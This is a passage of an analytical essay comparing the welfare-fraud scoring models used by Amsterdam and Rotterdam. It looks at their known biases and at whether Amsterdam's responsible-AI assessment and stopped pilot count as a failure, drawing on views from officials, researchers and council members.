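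Rotterdam knew more about how its model treated different groups than Lighthouse implies in its account of Smart Check. Lighthouse writes that the city had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, which is true of one test script. But in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Rotterdam's director of income explains that the city ran similar tests and found that some groups were over- or underrepresented among the people with the highest scores. The city removed some of the variables that could stand in for ethnicity, but kept using the model until 2021, when it suspended it after a critical outside review.

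Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before launch by examining the model's categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. The training data also contained clear warnings. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet youth raised a person's score more than any other attribute.

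Both cities therefore knew of biases in their models. Amsterdam tried to correct them, tested the result on a limited number of real applications and stopped within months. Rotterdam continued for years and investigated thousands of people. This suggests that a pilot that can really be stopped can limit the harm, but other differences between the cities may also explain the outcome. Amsterdam started later, after the childcare scandal had made officials more cautious, and its model was much simpler.

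### Did the assessment fail?

People who worked on Smart Check or studied it disagree about what went wrong. Lighthouse presents the project as a test of "responsible AI", the attempt to build principles such as fairness and transparency into a system's design. It concludes that Amsterdam followed all the usual advice and still failed. That fits the assessment before the pilot, which predicted a fairer and more effective system. However, the city did not follow all the advice it received, since the Participation Council had told it to stop 20 months earlier.

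The argument that the assessment worked is persuasive for the pilot but less so for the earlier stages. The city measured the results in use and ended the project before it could affect many more people. De Koning describes the approach as scientific, meant to find out whether the model would work. But the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot took part in an experiment that their representatives had opposed. Members of the city council also had little chance to object, because they learned of Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

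The third view is that Amsterdam should never have tried. De Zwart doubts it is legitimate to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the plan from the start. Better safeguards might not have changed their minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of a study on AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust and did not overcome benefit recipients' fundamental rejection of such systems.

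De Zwart and van der Vliet would consider the scoring illegitimate even if the model had passed every test, so the pilot's results can't show whether they are right. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, makes a similar point when she says that questions such as "What is bias?" can't be reduced to a checkbox. She also asks what else the city could have done with the money. The city estimates that it spent about €535,000, which is less than three months of the savings it had projected but never achieved.

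Amsterdam's case shows that a system can be unfair in use even if its developers complete the recommended assessments and correct the biases they find. One case can't show how often such assessments fail, or whether Smart Check would have worked with a higher threshold and another year of development. It also doesn't show that welfare screening is fairer without AI. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had itself found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
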